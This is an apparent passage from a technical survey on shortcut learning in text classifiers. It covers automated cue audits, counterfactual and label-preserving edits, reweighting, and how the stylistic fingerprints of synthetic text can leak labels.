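A correlation in the data does not prove that a classifier relies on it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) selected 300 SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly. They then rewrote each premise to change the correct label, without changing the hypothesis. For instance, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise in which she walks an ox through a green field, but follows from one in which she rides it across the Sahara. A model that uses only the hypothesis would still answer "contradiction" after the rewrite.

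RoBERTa, trained on the ordinary SNLI data with both sentences, correctly classified 76% to 90% of the edited examples for five of the six possible label changes. It scored 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment, so it may still have relied on the hypothesis alone in some of those cases. This result is compatible with BERT's failure on HANS, because that test involved a different cue and a weaker model.

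The procedure in *UNMASK* begins with a search for possible cues and ends with the editing test. For MNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava started with a sample of 5,000 training examples.

1. **Propose cues.** The language model GPT-4o reads batches of 40 examples without their labels and suggests up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false, such as a test for whether the premise and hypothesis share more than two words. This produced 625 candidates.
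2. **Check the code.** A second language model, Qwen3-32B, compares each test with its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. After the procedure merged near-duplicates, 172 candidates remained. Running code is more reliable than asking a model whether a cue is present. In a separate check on ten simple features, Qwen3-32B agreed with the code 93.9% of the time, and only 84.8% for features that combined several conditions.
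3. **Test the correlations.** Fisher's exact test compares each cue with each of the three labels. A cue must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass a correction for the number of tests.
4. **Repeat on held-out data.** The surviving correlations must appear again in the 30% of the sample that the procedure had set aside. It then groups cues that tend to occur together and keeps the ten highest-scoring representatives.
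5. **Screen the classifier.** The procedure looks at examples where the cue is present but its usual label is wrong. The classifier must predict that label more often there than when the cue is absent.
6. **Edit the cue out.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue while keeping the relation between the two sentences. The code confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new version without being told the intended answer. GPT-4o revises rejected edits.
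7. **Measure the shift.** The procedure compares the classifier's predictions before and after each edit.

The correction in step 3 is necessary because 172 cues and three labels give 516 tests. If none of the cues were related to the labels, about 26 tests would still fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k at which

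p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k / 516

It accepts every result up to that rank. The aim is to keep false discoveries to an average of 5% of the accepted results.

Step 6 produces *label-preserving edits*, which change a surface cue but leave the intended property and the label alone. For the label y that normally accompanies the cue, the shift on one example is

Δp = p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text)

For example, if the probability of entailment falls from 0.80 to 0.65, Δp is −15 percentage points. Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as a shortcut if the average drop exceeds 3 points and is significant at the 1% level in a paired t-test.

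All ten cues passed the screening in step 5 on both models, but the edits confirmed only nine on BERT and six on RoBERTa. Examples with and without a cue can differ in other ways, so the screening alone would have overstated RoBERTa's reliance. Five of the ten cues illustrate the range:

| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average shift, BERT (points) | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
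| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The cue with the highest odds ratio was not confirmed for either model, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as evidence that models do not necessarily rely on a cue that correlates strongly with the label. This evidence is weak because the test had only 27 distinct examples and about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. BERT's average shift on this cue was also nearly as large as its shift on negation. RoBERTa's results on the three cues confirmed only for BERT are better evidence, because its shifts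 were below 3 points in all three training runs, though each test used fewer than 80 examples.

The edits are another source of error. A human reviewer checked 100 of them and judged that 94 had kept the correct label, including 45 of the 50 from MNLI. With one MNLI edit in ten changing the label, a classifier that correctly lowered its probability by 50 points on those edits would show an average drop of 5 points. The real distortion is probably smaller, because the five MNLI failures were borderline cases, such as "never" becoming "rarely". Edits also often removed several cues at once, so the shift can overstate the effect of any one cue.

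The procedure found ten cues in each of the sentiment datasets SST-2 and IMDB, with average odds ratios of about 5. It could test five of them on SST-2 and eight on IMDB, and confirmed none, with average drops of only 0.3 and 0.7 points. The cues were words such as "excellent" and "worst", which express the sentiment the classifier is meant to detect. An edit has to remove the word but keep the sentiment, so a classifier that detects sentiment should barely change its answer.

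This result is a useful check on the method, but sentiment classifiers may still use shortcuts. The procedure tested no cues unrelated to sentiment, and the experiment used one BERT model per dataset. Planted names and writing styles have misled sentiment classifiers in other experiments.

On CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and non-toxic comments, the edits confirmed all ten cues on both models. Six cues contained names of groups, such as religions or ethnicities. The largest drop, about 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so a developer still has to decide which confirmed cues the classifier should stop using.

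A complete run on MNLI cost about $9.54 in language model fees. Most of this was spent on the edits, which is a reason to run the statistical tests first.

### Reducing reliance and removing the cues

Code that detects a cue can also sort the training examples into groups by cue and label. For CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava balanced these groups and retrained only the last layer of each classifier on them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% in 2023 with the same kind of retraining, but they needed hand-labelled groups. The automatic search replaced the hand labels without a loss of accuracy, even though it never found the cues for mentions of men or women.

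A different method worked best on MNLI. It trained the classifier alongside a small model that received only the cues, so the classifier learned less from examples that could be labelled from the cues alone. It also gave more weight to rare combinations of cue and label. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.41% to 64.99%, while its accuracy on MNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points.

The method left most of the shortcut in place for some constructions. On HANS examples where the correct answer was "non-entailment", BERT's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 55.5% for general word overlap, but it reached only 19.3% when the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise and 34.7% when it was a complete grammatical unit. On CivilComments, the method was also much less effective than retraining the last layer, so finding the right cues is not enough to tell which remedy will work.

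Namjoo and colleagues changed the data instead. Their algorithm, Audit-Prune, removes the answer pairs that contribute most to the surface pattern. For each measurement, it calculates the difference between the true and false answers in standard deviations. If the difference has the same direction as in the whole dataset, the algorithm multiplies its size by the size of the logistic regression's weight for that measurement. A pair's score is the sum of these products. For example, if true answers had more negation across the dataset and the weight for negation were 0.8, a pair whose true answer had two standard deviations more negation would get 1.6 points for it, while a pair whose false answer had more would get none.

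The algorithm removes the pair with the highest score, retrains the logistic regression, and repeats until the AUC is at most 0.53. It then puts back any pairs that do not push the AUC above that limit. On TruthfulQA this left 476 of the 790 pairs, with an AUC of 0.528. Removing the same number of pairs at random left the AUC at 0.715. AFLite, an older method that removes the examples linear classifiers predict most easily from a language model's representations, left it at 0.603. However, the comparison favours Audit-Prune because it uses the same six measurements that Audit-Prune was designed to balance.

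A more independent test used 131 new pairs whose false answers had the negation, hedging and greater length typical of true answers in TruthfulQA. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on the representations of nine language models, using first the full dataset and then the cleaned one. Cleaning improved eight of the nine classifiers on the new pairs, five of them significantly. The classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B improved from 26.7% to 45.0%, still below chance. On another 131 pairs, written without instructions to reverse the cues, none of the nine changed significantly.

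Pruning also changed what the benchmark covers. It kept only 1 of the 10 questions about politics and 6 of the 22 about superstitions, but all 11 in a category about confusion over locations. For a training set, losing 40% of the examples would be another drawback. Writing new texts for the missing combinations of cue and label avoids that loss, but someone then has to check the new labels.

### Cues nobody proposed

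An audit based on a list of cues cannot find a cue that is missing from the list. *UNMASK* suggests cues automatically, but each one must fit into a line of code. Ravuru and Srivastava note that this excludes topic, style and other cues that depend on meaning. They also applied the first stages of *UNMASK* to RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. None of the 95 candidate cues for the part about following precise instructions survived the statistical tests. The researchers could not tell whether that part has no surface cues or only cues that their code cannot express.

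Feng and colleagues argue that no list of tests can be complete, because anyone who could write down every necessary test would already have a set of rules that solves the task. Their example is SWAG, a dataset of sentence endings. Its creators selected wrong answers that fooled a group of weak classifiers, including some that received only part of the input. BERT then solved the dataset easily using the full input.

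Some methods search for patterns without a list of suspected cues. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (2022) learned a grammar from the dataset and looked for phrase structures that predict the label. AFLite does not need named cues. But a more powerful search also finds patterns that express the intended property, and AFLite can remove examples simply because a classifier has learned to do the task, so someone still has to interpret the results.

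An auditor can check for shortcuts without naming the cues in advance by training a classifier to predict each text's source instead of its label, since the source is not part of the intended property. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports such a test on 18 datasets used for malicious-prompt classifiers. A logistic regression on internal features of the language model Llama 3.1 8B identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy, against a baseline of 5.6%. Such a result shows that a classifier could learn cues that distinguish the sources, but not which cues they are. If some sources contain mostly malicious prompts and others mostly harmless ones, a classifier can predict many of the labels just by recognising the source.

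## Why pairs that differ only in the intended property help

Counterfactual pairs can counter cues that nobody has identified, whereas an audit can only address known ones. If an editor turns a negative film review into a positive one and changes nothing else, the genre, the actors' names and all other unchanged features appear once with each label, so none of them can help a classifier tell the two reviews apart.

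### Rewriting texts to change the label

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to make such label-flipping edits. They drew 2,500 film reviews from IMDb, half positive and half negative, after excluding the longest fifth of the collection. Two workers revised each review, with instructions to make the opposite label apply, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. The researchers read all the revisions and rejected about 2%. They kept one revision for each of 2,440 reviews and none for the other 60, which gave 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

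A review has no single minimal edit. Some workers swapped adjectives, so that a "thoroughly captivating" thriller became "thoroughly mind numbing". Others put praise in scare quotes, wrote that something was "supposed to be" fantastic, or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. On average, two workers editing the same review both changed only about a quarter of the positions that either one changed, and they agreed less on longer reviews.

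For natural language inference, the researchers started from 2,500 SNLI examples. Workers rewrote the hypothesis once for each of the two other labels, and in a separate task did the same with the premise. For the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", they changed the hypothesis "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field", changing the label from entailment to contradiction. Three other workers checked each new example. After discarding about 9% of the data, the researchers had 6,664 edited training examples, four for each original. They paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, and spent $10,778 on the whole study. Workers took about five minutes to revise a review.

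They then trained several classifiers on film reviews, using the originals, the revisions or both. The combination of originals and label-flipped revisions is called *counterfactually augmented data*. The table gives accuracy on original and revised test reviews for three of the classifiers: a linear classifier based on word counts, a Bi-LSTM (an older kind of neural network, trained here from scratch) and BERT.

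| Training reviews | Linear, original / revised | Bi-LSTM, original / revised | BERT, original / revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% / 51.0% | 79.3% / 55.7% | 87.4% / 82.2% |
| 1,700 revisions | 58.3% / 91.2% | 62.5% / 89.1% | 80.4% / 90.8% |
| Both, 3,400 in all | 83.7% / 87.3% | 81.5% / 92.0% | 88.5% / 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% / 54.3% | 80.4% / 59.6% | 90.2% / 86.1% |
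| 19,000 originals | 87.8% / 60.9% | 86.3% / 68.0% | 93.2% / 88.3% |

(The paper's introduction gives 81.7% instead of 81.5% for the Bi-LSTM trained on both.)

Trained on 1,700 original reviews, the linear classifier did no better than guessing on the revised ones, and the Bi-LSTM did only slightly better. Adding more originals helped much less than adding pairs. The Bi-LSTM reached 68.0% on revised reviews after training on 19,000 originals, but 92.0% after training on 3,400 texts in pairs. BERT lost only about 5 points on the revised reviews even without pairs. The researchers suggest that its pretraining may have exposed it to text in which the spurious correlations of film reviews do not hold.

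When the linear classifier was trained on the originals alone, it gave "horror" a strong negative weight and "romantic" a strong positive one. Workers had no reason to change these words, so each occurs about equally often with both labels in the combined data, and their weights fall almost to zero.

In another test, the researchers deleted the edited passages from the original training reviews, leaving text compatible with either label. Trained on that text, the linear classifier still reached 57.8% on intact test reviews and the Bi-LSTM 60.2%. The words that workers had left unedited therefore weakly predicted the label. BERT got 49.2%, so it gained nothing usable from them.

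Accuracy on revised reviews may overstate the benefit, because the same pool of workers wrote the revisions for training and testing, and their edits have a recognisable style. Tests on other kinds of text are therefore more informative. With equal amounts of training data, the paired data gave better results than originals alone in 14 of 15 comparisons on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. Some gains were very large, but the test sets contained unequal numbers of positive and negative texts. A follow-up paper, *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), used balanced test sets. The paired data gave better results in all 12 comparisons, by 1.7 to 10.2 points. For one simple word-based classifier, the gain on Amazon reviews was 4.3 points, compared with 15.7 on the unbalanced test set.

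The inference pairs had a more direct effect on a known shortcut, predicting the label from the hypothesis alone. Rewriting the premise pairs the same hypothesis with all three labels, so a classifier that ignores the premise gets contradictory training examples. A Bi-LSTM given only hypotheses scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 original examples, but 44.0% after training on the same number of mostly edited examples. Always choosing the most common label gives 34.7%. For BERT, which received both sentences, the same change of training data raised accuracy on examples with revised premises from 44.6% to 64.6%. Training on all of the roughly 500,000 SNLI examples gave only 54.3%.

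### A linear model of the effect

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain the benefit with a model small enough to solve by hand. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the simplest version, each text has only two features: r, which expresses the intended property, and s, a surface cue. Both equal the label plus independent random noise with variance 1:

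r = y + e₁

s = y + e₂

A linear classifier gives each text the score w₁r + w₂s and predicts the label with the same sign as the score. Least-squares training chooses the weights that minimise the average squared difference between the score and y. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations, in which E means the average over the training data:

w₁E[r²] + w₂E[rs] = E[ry]

w₁E[rs] + w₂E[s²] = E[sy]

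The averages are easy to work out. E[r²] is 2, because the label contributes 1 and the noise contributes 1, and E[s²] is 2 for the same reason. E[rs], E[ry] and E[sy] are all 1, because the noise averages out and y² is always 1. The equations become

2w₁ + w₂ = 1

w₁ + 2w₂ = 1

and the solution is w₁ = w₂ = 1/3. The classifier relies on the cue as much as on the property, since both have the same relation to the label. These are the weights for unlimited data, so collecting more texts of the same kind would not change them.

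An ideal edit moves r to where it would be for the opposite label and leaves s alone. It does this by subtracting 2y from r. The edited text has the label −y and the features

r = −y + e₁

s = y + e₂

In the edited texts, r is still the label plus noise, but s now points to the wrong label. When half the training data consists of edits, the average product of s and the label is ½(1) + ½(−1) = 0. The average of rs is zero for the same reason. The equations reduce to

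2w₁ = 1

2w₂ = 0

so the weights are 1/2 and 0. The classifier ignores the cue, although no one has named it or changed it.

The accuracies follow from the normal distribution. Without pairs, a prediction is correct when y(r + s) is positive. This quantity has mean 2 and variance 2, so it is positive with probability Φ(2/√2), or about 92%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With pairs only r counts, and the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%. The advantage changes sides when the link between cue and label changes:

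| Link between cue and label in the test data | Trained without pairs | Trained with ideal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92% | 84% |
| None | 76% | 84% |
| Reversed | 50% | 84% |

Training on pairs lowers the score by 8 points on data like the original training data, because the classifier stops relying on a cue that does predict the label there. Classifiers trained with and without pairs do equally well when the correlation between the cue and the label is about 41% of its original strength. A developer who expects the correlation to last would do better without pairs.

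The loss in accuracy was smaller in Kaushik and colleagues' experiments. Training on paired data instead of the same number of originals lowered BERT's accuracy on original film reviews from 90.2% to 88.5% and on original SNLI examples from 77.8% to 73.5%. The Bi-LSTM's accuracy on original reviews rose slightly. Paired data can therefore succeed in reducing reliance on a shortcut even if accuracy falls slightly on a test set from the same source as the originals. A developer who chooses between datasets by that score alone may choose the one with the shortcut.

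The calculation assumes that an edit changes every feature that expresses the property. If the edit changes only some of them, the classifier may stop using the others.

### Replacing words with noise

In this model, the property and the cue each carry independent evidence about the label, so using both makes sense. A classifier can also rely on a cue that adds nothing to a perfect reading of the property. Kaushik and colleagues show this with a model in which a hidden factor affects both the property and the cue, but only the property affects the label. If the classifier measures the property exactly, least squares gives the cue zero weight. Suppose instead that the measurement contains noise of variance v. With every other variance and coefficient in the model set to 1, the weights are

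3 / (3 + 2v) for the property

v / (3 + 2v) for the cue

At v = 1, the two values are 0.6 and 0.2. As v grows, the first approaches 0 and the second approaches 0.5. The researchers argue that a neural network's imperfect representation of a text acts like this noise. A classifier that can only partly detect sentiment would then use genre to compensate.

If editors change the words that express the property, adding noise to those words should make a classifier rely more on cues and do worse on other kinds of text. Adding noise to the unedited words should have the opposite effect. To test this, the researchers replaced increasing shares of one set or the other in the training data with random words. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they replaced the whole set.

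| Classifier and training data | Words replaced | Same source | Other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, film reviews | Edited | −11 | −28.7 (Yelp) |
| Linear, film reviews | Unedited | −10 | +1.5 (Yelp) |
| BERT, film reviews | Edited | −18.4 | −31.4 (Yelp) |
| BERT, film reviews | Unedited | −16.1 | −13.6 (Yelp) |

Both kinds of noise hurt the linear classifier by similar amounts on film reviews, but only noise in the edited words hurt it on Yelp. BERT's results fit the prediction less well. Noise in the edited words hurt it more on Yelp, but noise in the unedited words did not help.

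On natural language inference, the researchers used words that people had highlighted as the reason for the label. Replacing these words lowered BERT's accuracy from 91.6% to 71.9% on SNLI and from 75.6% to 53.3% on one part of MNLI, while replacing the other words lowered it to 85.4% and 70.8%. This comparison is weaker because the researchers kept only examples with at least ten highlighted words. Many of these had more highlighted words than other words, so replacing the highlighted ones destroyed more of the text.

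They also selected the important words automatically, using either a classifier's attention weights or the gradients of its output. Replacing these words did not produce the predicted pattern. People's selections apparently contained information that these two automatic methods missed.

### Changing the cue and keeping the label

A label-preserving edit also breaks a spurious correlation, but it does so by changing the spurious feature instead of the label. In the linear model, an edit that subtracts 2y from s and leaves r and the label unchanged makes the averages of sy and rs zero. The weights are again 1/2 on r and 0 on s.

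Suppose all the harmful requests in a dataset are formal and all the harmless ones are casual. Label-flipping edits turn formal harmful requests into formal harmless ones, and casual harmless requests into casual harmful ones. Edits that change only the tone make the formal harmful requests casual and the casual harmless ones formal. Either method adds examples of both missing combinations.

A label-preserving edit works only on cues that someone has identified, such as tone. A label-flipping edit can break correlations with cues that nobody has noticed, as long as the editor leaves those cues unchanged and can change the intended property completely. As Joshi and He put it, label-preserving edits keep a classifier from being over-sensitive, which would mean, for example, that it changes its answer when only the tone changes. Label-flipping edits reduce under-sensitivity, where the classifier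 keeps its answer although the correct label has changed.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* turns the aim of label-preserving edits into a definition. Let Z be the cue, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′. If Z is the type of cuisine, a sentiment classifier should give the same output for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food".

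Ordinary datasets contain only one version of each text, so nobody can check the definition on them directly. The researchers derived weaker conditions that can be checked, and the right condition depends on the causal relationship between the text and the label. For example, a reviewer's opinion of a film influences both the star rating and the text, so an invariant classifier's outputs must have the same distribution for every value of the cue *among texts with the same label*. If the label is instead the number of readers who find a review helpful, it is an effect of the text. When the cue and that label are linked only because a third factor influences both, the outputs must have the same distribution for every value of the cue *across all texts*.

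Training can include a penalty for violating either condition. In one experiment, researchers planted a cue in clothing reviews by altering the words "the" and "a", then switched the cue in the test reviews. With the penalty that suited the data, 1.4% of the predicted labels changed. With the other penalty, at least 2.8% changed, and strong versions of it greatly reduced accuracy. On a task with natural reviews, the wrong penalty made the classifier more sensitive to the cue than it was with no penalty.

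Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient for invariance, because it applies to groups of texts, while invariance is defined for each text. Training on accurate pairs enforces that definition directly, but it requires writing a second version of each text.

The same paper also proves a result for new data in which the link between the cue and the label has changed, but the proportion of each label and the causal relations have not. Under some further conditions on the data, the invariant classifier that was best on the training data is also the best *invariant* classifier on the new data. A classifier that uses the cue may still beat it. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which are more helpful. A classifier of helpfulness that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore this extra detail, even if it would be useful everywhere. Anyone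 who controls a cue should therefore consider what else changes with it.

The guarantee also does not cover changes in how texts express the property. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the example of "boring", which may be a stronger sign of a negative review for a book than for a kitchen appliance. The word expresses sentiment in both cases, so training on pairs of book reviews would lead a classifier to use it but could not correct its weight for appliances.

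### Rewriting compared with reweighting

A developer who knows the cue could avoid rewriting texts by giving more weight to the rare combinations of cue and label. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, argue that this needs more data. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by

P(label) × P(cue) / P(label and cue together)

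With unlimited data, reweighting stops the cue from predicting the label, but with limited data the result depends heavily on a few examples. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 requests, half of them harmful and half formal, of which 950 follow the pattern "harmful and formal" or "harmless and casual". Each of those 950 gets a weight of 0.25/0.475, or about 0.53, while each of the 50 exceptions gets a weight of 0.25/0.025, or 10. The exceptions therefore account for half of the total weight, and the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is equivalent to about 190 equally weighted texts. If the dataset contains no exceptions, reweighting cannot help.

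Rewriting gives every one of the 1,000 texts a version with each value of the cue. Feder and colleagues prove a bound for this case. With probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier's error on data where the cue and the label are unrelated is at most

error on the rewritten training data + √(log(1/δ)/N) + D + λ

Here N is the number of original texts, and D is the average distance between the distribution of the rewritten texts and the distribution all the texts would have had if each had been written with that value of the cue. The last term, λ, vanishes as the rewrites become accurate. In the corresponding bound for reweighting, the sampling error also grows with the strength of the link between cue and label. The bound for rewriting does not have this dependence, but it adds D, which more data cannot reduce. Rewriting therefore needs fewer examples only if the rewrites are accurate.

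Feder and colleagues mainly applied their method to medical notes. Patients with certain conditions tend to see certain doctors, so a classifier can learn to recognise a doctor's style instead of the condition. Rewriting a note in another doctor's style can introduce false information. If that doctor mostly treats patients with high blood pressure and always records it, a careless rewrite may add an invented blood pressure reading. Feder and colleagues therefore matched patients with similar medications and laboratory results before estimating how the second doctor would have written the note. On notes from other hospitals, this improved precision in recognising clinical conditions by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8. In that experiment they changed the numerical representations of the notes, not the wording.

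In one experiment, researchers selected restaurant reviews for training so that mentioning food was correlated with the rating. They then had a language model rewrite each review, using as examples other reviews with similar ratings that differed from it in whether they mentioned food. Accuracy on data without the correlation rose from 64% to 75%, compared with 68% for reweighting. Asking the language model to write more examples lowered accuracy to 62%, so the gain did not come from having more text. When the training reviews were not selected to create the correlation, rewriting changed accuracy only from 85% to 84%.

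### How accurate the edits must be

Feder and colleagues also tested deliberately poor edits on artificial data with two labels and a cue that had eight possible values. These edits moved an example's cue, on average, only part of the way to its new value. They did more harm when the cue and the label were strongly correlated, but even then, edits that moved the cue only about a fifth of the way gave better accuracy than the alternatives, including reweighting.

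This result is probably too optimistic for text. The corrupted edits still moved the cue in the right direction and didn't change the intended property, whereas a bad rewrite can change the label or, as *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* warns, introduce a new spurious correlation.

Early attempts to automate label-flipping edits are consistent with this concern. Kaushik and colleagues used four methods dating from 2017 to 2020 to reverse the sentiment of the film reviews, one sentence at a time. In 48 comparisons across classifiers and test sets, training with the automatic revisions added beat training on an equally large set of originals only 8 times. The crowd workers' revisions did better than the automatic ones in every comparison. On Yelp, for example, the linear classifier scored 85.6% with human revisions, 81.9% with originals alone and between 67.8% and 81.3% with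 the automatic revisions.

Current language models write much better edits, but quality still matters. *Macro* (2026) used Gemma 3 12B to produce label-flipped texts for two multilingual classification datasets. Texts from its own method improved accuracy on both original test sets, while texts from a simpler method, DG-CF, lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%. Fine-tuning on the originals had already achieved most of the possible improvement, and these tests did not measure reliance on shortcuts. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) comes closer to measuring that reliance because it tested classifiers on human-written counterfactuals. On SIB200, one of the same datasets, adding model-written counterfactuals to the training data generally improved accuracy across languages.

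### How much the two classes must share

Real datasets often contain both paired and unpaired texts. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, varied the proportion of paired texts while keeping the number of training texts almost constant. Their classifier is trained to identify which of two English Bible translations a five-verse passage comes from, so style is the intended property and content is the surface cue. Every passage exists in both translations, so the researchers could choose how many to include in both.

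They measure this overlap with

α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the style label before seeing the text, and the mutual information I(C; S) is how much knowing the passage reduces that uncertainty. In this design, α also equals the fraction of each translation's passages that appear in both translations. At α = 0, each passage appears in only one translation, so its content fully determines the label. At α = 1, every passage appears in both, so content gives no information about the label.

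They trained RoBERTa-large at six levels of overlap and tested each version on new passages at every level. The two extreme test sets show the trend most clearly:

| Overlap in training (α) | Accuracy when content predicts the label | Accuracy when content does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.2 | 88.5% | 65.4% |
| 0.4 | 84.2% | 75.5% |
| 0.6 | 84.8% | 81.8% |
| 0.8 | 85.6% | 86.7% |
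| 1.0 | 87.4% | 86.7% |

Without shared passages, the classifier scored 94.9% on a test set with the same bias, but was barely better than guessing when content no longer helped. With complete sharing, it scored between 85% and 88% on all six test sets, despite training on half as many different passages, since each took up two places in the training set. On the biased test set, however, it scored 7.5 points lower than the classifier trained without sharing.

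Partial pairing gave most of the improvement. An overlap of 0.8 worked as well as 1.0 on the unbiased test set, and 0.6 came within 5 points. The results with three to five translations were less consistent, but classifiers trained with more overlap still generally transferred better.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the classifier's internal representation still contained the content. They froze the trained classifier and fitted a linear map to match each passage with the same passage in the other translation. The map found the right match more than 70% of the time for classifiers trained without overlap and less than 10% of the time for those trained with full overlap. This difference developed gradually during fine-tuning. All the classifiers represented content about equally well at the start, but those trained on shared passages lost it faster.

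The amount of overlap a developer needs will depend on the task. The researchers tested only one kind of model and left out translations that were too easy to recognise, so the ones they used are similar in style. The measure α also counts two passages as entirely different even if they are about the same subject. The training and test passages never overlapped, so the shortcut must have been broader than memorised verses. The researchers assigned the unshared passages to the translations in order, which probably gave each translation different parts of the Bible, with different subjects and names. For a dataset of harmful and harmless requests, the equivalent fault would be to draw the two classes from different topics.

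## How to keep style from giving away the label

The two classes of a dataset have to share both style and topics. If people write the harmless requests and a language model writes the harmful ones, a classifier can tell them apart by author. A text's *source signature* is the set of recognisable traces of who or what wrote it. *Style control* means giving every label the same mix of tones, lengths, formats and origins.

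### How recognisable a language model's text is

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chat models, including ChatGPT and Claude, and fine-tuned a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. The classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of what distinguishes the models is their choice of words, since accuracy was still 88.9% after the researchers removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words of every answer.

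Prompt instructions do little to hide a model's style. A classifier identified which of four smaller models wrote an answer with 96.3% accuracy on ordinary answers, 93.0% when the prompt asked for one paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when it asked for plain text without formatting. Changing how a model samples its words adds little variety, since a classifier could barely tell two sampling methods apart (59.6% at best, where chance is 50%). Rewriting also leaves much of the style intact. After another language model paraphrased all the answers from the five chat models, a classifier still identified the source of 91.4% of them. Summarizing the answers in one paragraph lowered this to 58.1%.

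A more recent test found a larger effect from rewriting. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) used a simple linear classifier to tell eight models apart, so chance accuracy was 12.5%. The classifier's accuracy was 81.4% on the original answers and 55.9% after a full paraphrase and the removal of capitals, punctuation and formatting. Accuracy also varied by task, from 95.3% on arguments and advice to 35.9% on rewrites of a given text. A counterfactual edit is closer to a rewrite, so it probably shows weaker signs of which model produced it than a text written from scratch.

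Switching to another model replaces one stylistic signature with another. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that differences as small as the order of the training data can make models distinguishable.

Classifiers pick up these traces when they train on synthetic text. In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider could tell that a classifier had trained on such text. They fine-tuned BERT and DistilBERT on film reviews, news articles and emails, using only human-written texts for some classifiers and varying shares of synthetic texts for others. They gave each classifier 200 synthetic texts and recorded the average probability it assigned to the correct label. Classifiers that had trained on synthetic text assigned higher probabilities, and a threshold on this average separated the two groups with an average accuracy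 of 86.8%. The classifiers had therefore learned something specific to synthetic text, although this test can't show that they used it as a shortcut.

### When only some of the classes are synthetic

The clearest evidence of a shortcut comes from intent classification, the task of sorting messages to a chatbot by what the user wants, such as changing a booking. In *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026) first trained a classifier on synthetic messages for every intent. Its average F1 score on two chosen intents was 0.84. When they replaced the synthetic messages for all the other intents with equal amounts of human-written text, the score on those two fell to 0.38.

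According to the researchers, the language model's style now marked the two synthetic intents. Messages from real users lack that style, so the classifier assigned them to other intents. The experiment covers only two intents, but the situation is common. A developer who asks a language model for extra examples of only the rare classes produces the same kind of dataset.

Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, found a more extreme case. They trained RoBERTa-large on genuine news that ChatGPT had paraphrased and fake news that people had written. The classifier caught only 4.41% of the fake articles that ChatGPT had written. When such articles made up a third of the fake news in training, it caught 98.04%.

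Some of that recovery may have come from another cue. ChatGPT wrote the genuine articles by paraphrasing existing ones, but it invented the fake ones from a headline and a short description. The two kinds may therefore differ in more than their truth, and a classifier could learn those other differences instead.

### Why both members of a pair need the same style

In these experiments, origin predicted the label directly. Label-flipping edits in both directions prevent this because each label then has as many originals as edits. But origin can still do harm. The extension below of the linear model of counterfactual pairs illustrates how, though it is not a published result.

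In that model, r expresses the intended property and s is a surface cue. In original texts, each equals the label y plus noise with variance 1. We can add a feature t that is +1 in human-written text and −1 in text that a language model has written or edited.

Suppose people wrote all the positive training texts and a language model wrote all the negative ones. Then

t = y

for every training text. A classifier with weight 1 on t and 0 on everything else makes no errors, and no other weights can match it, because r and s contain noise. In use, the classifier receives text from real people, for which t is always +1. It calls every text positive and is right half the time.

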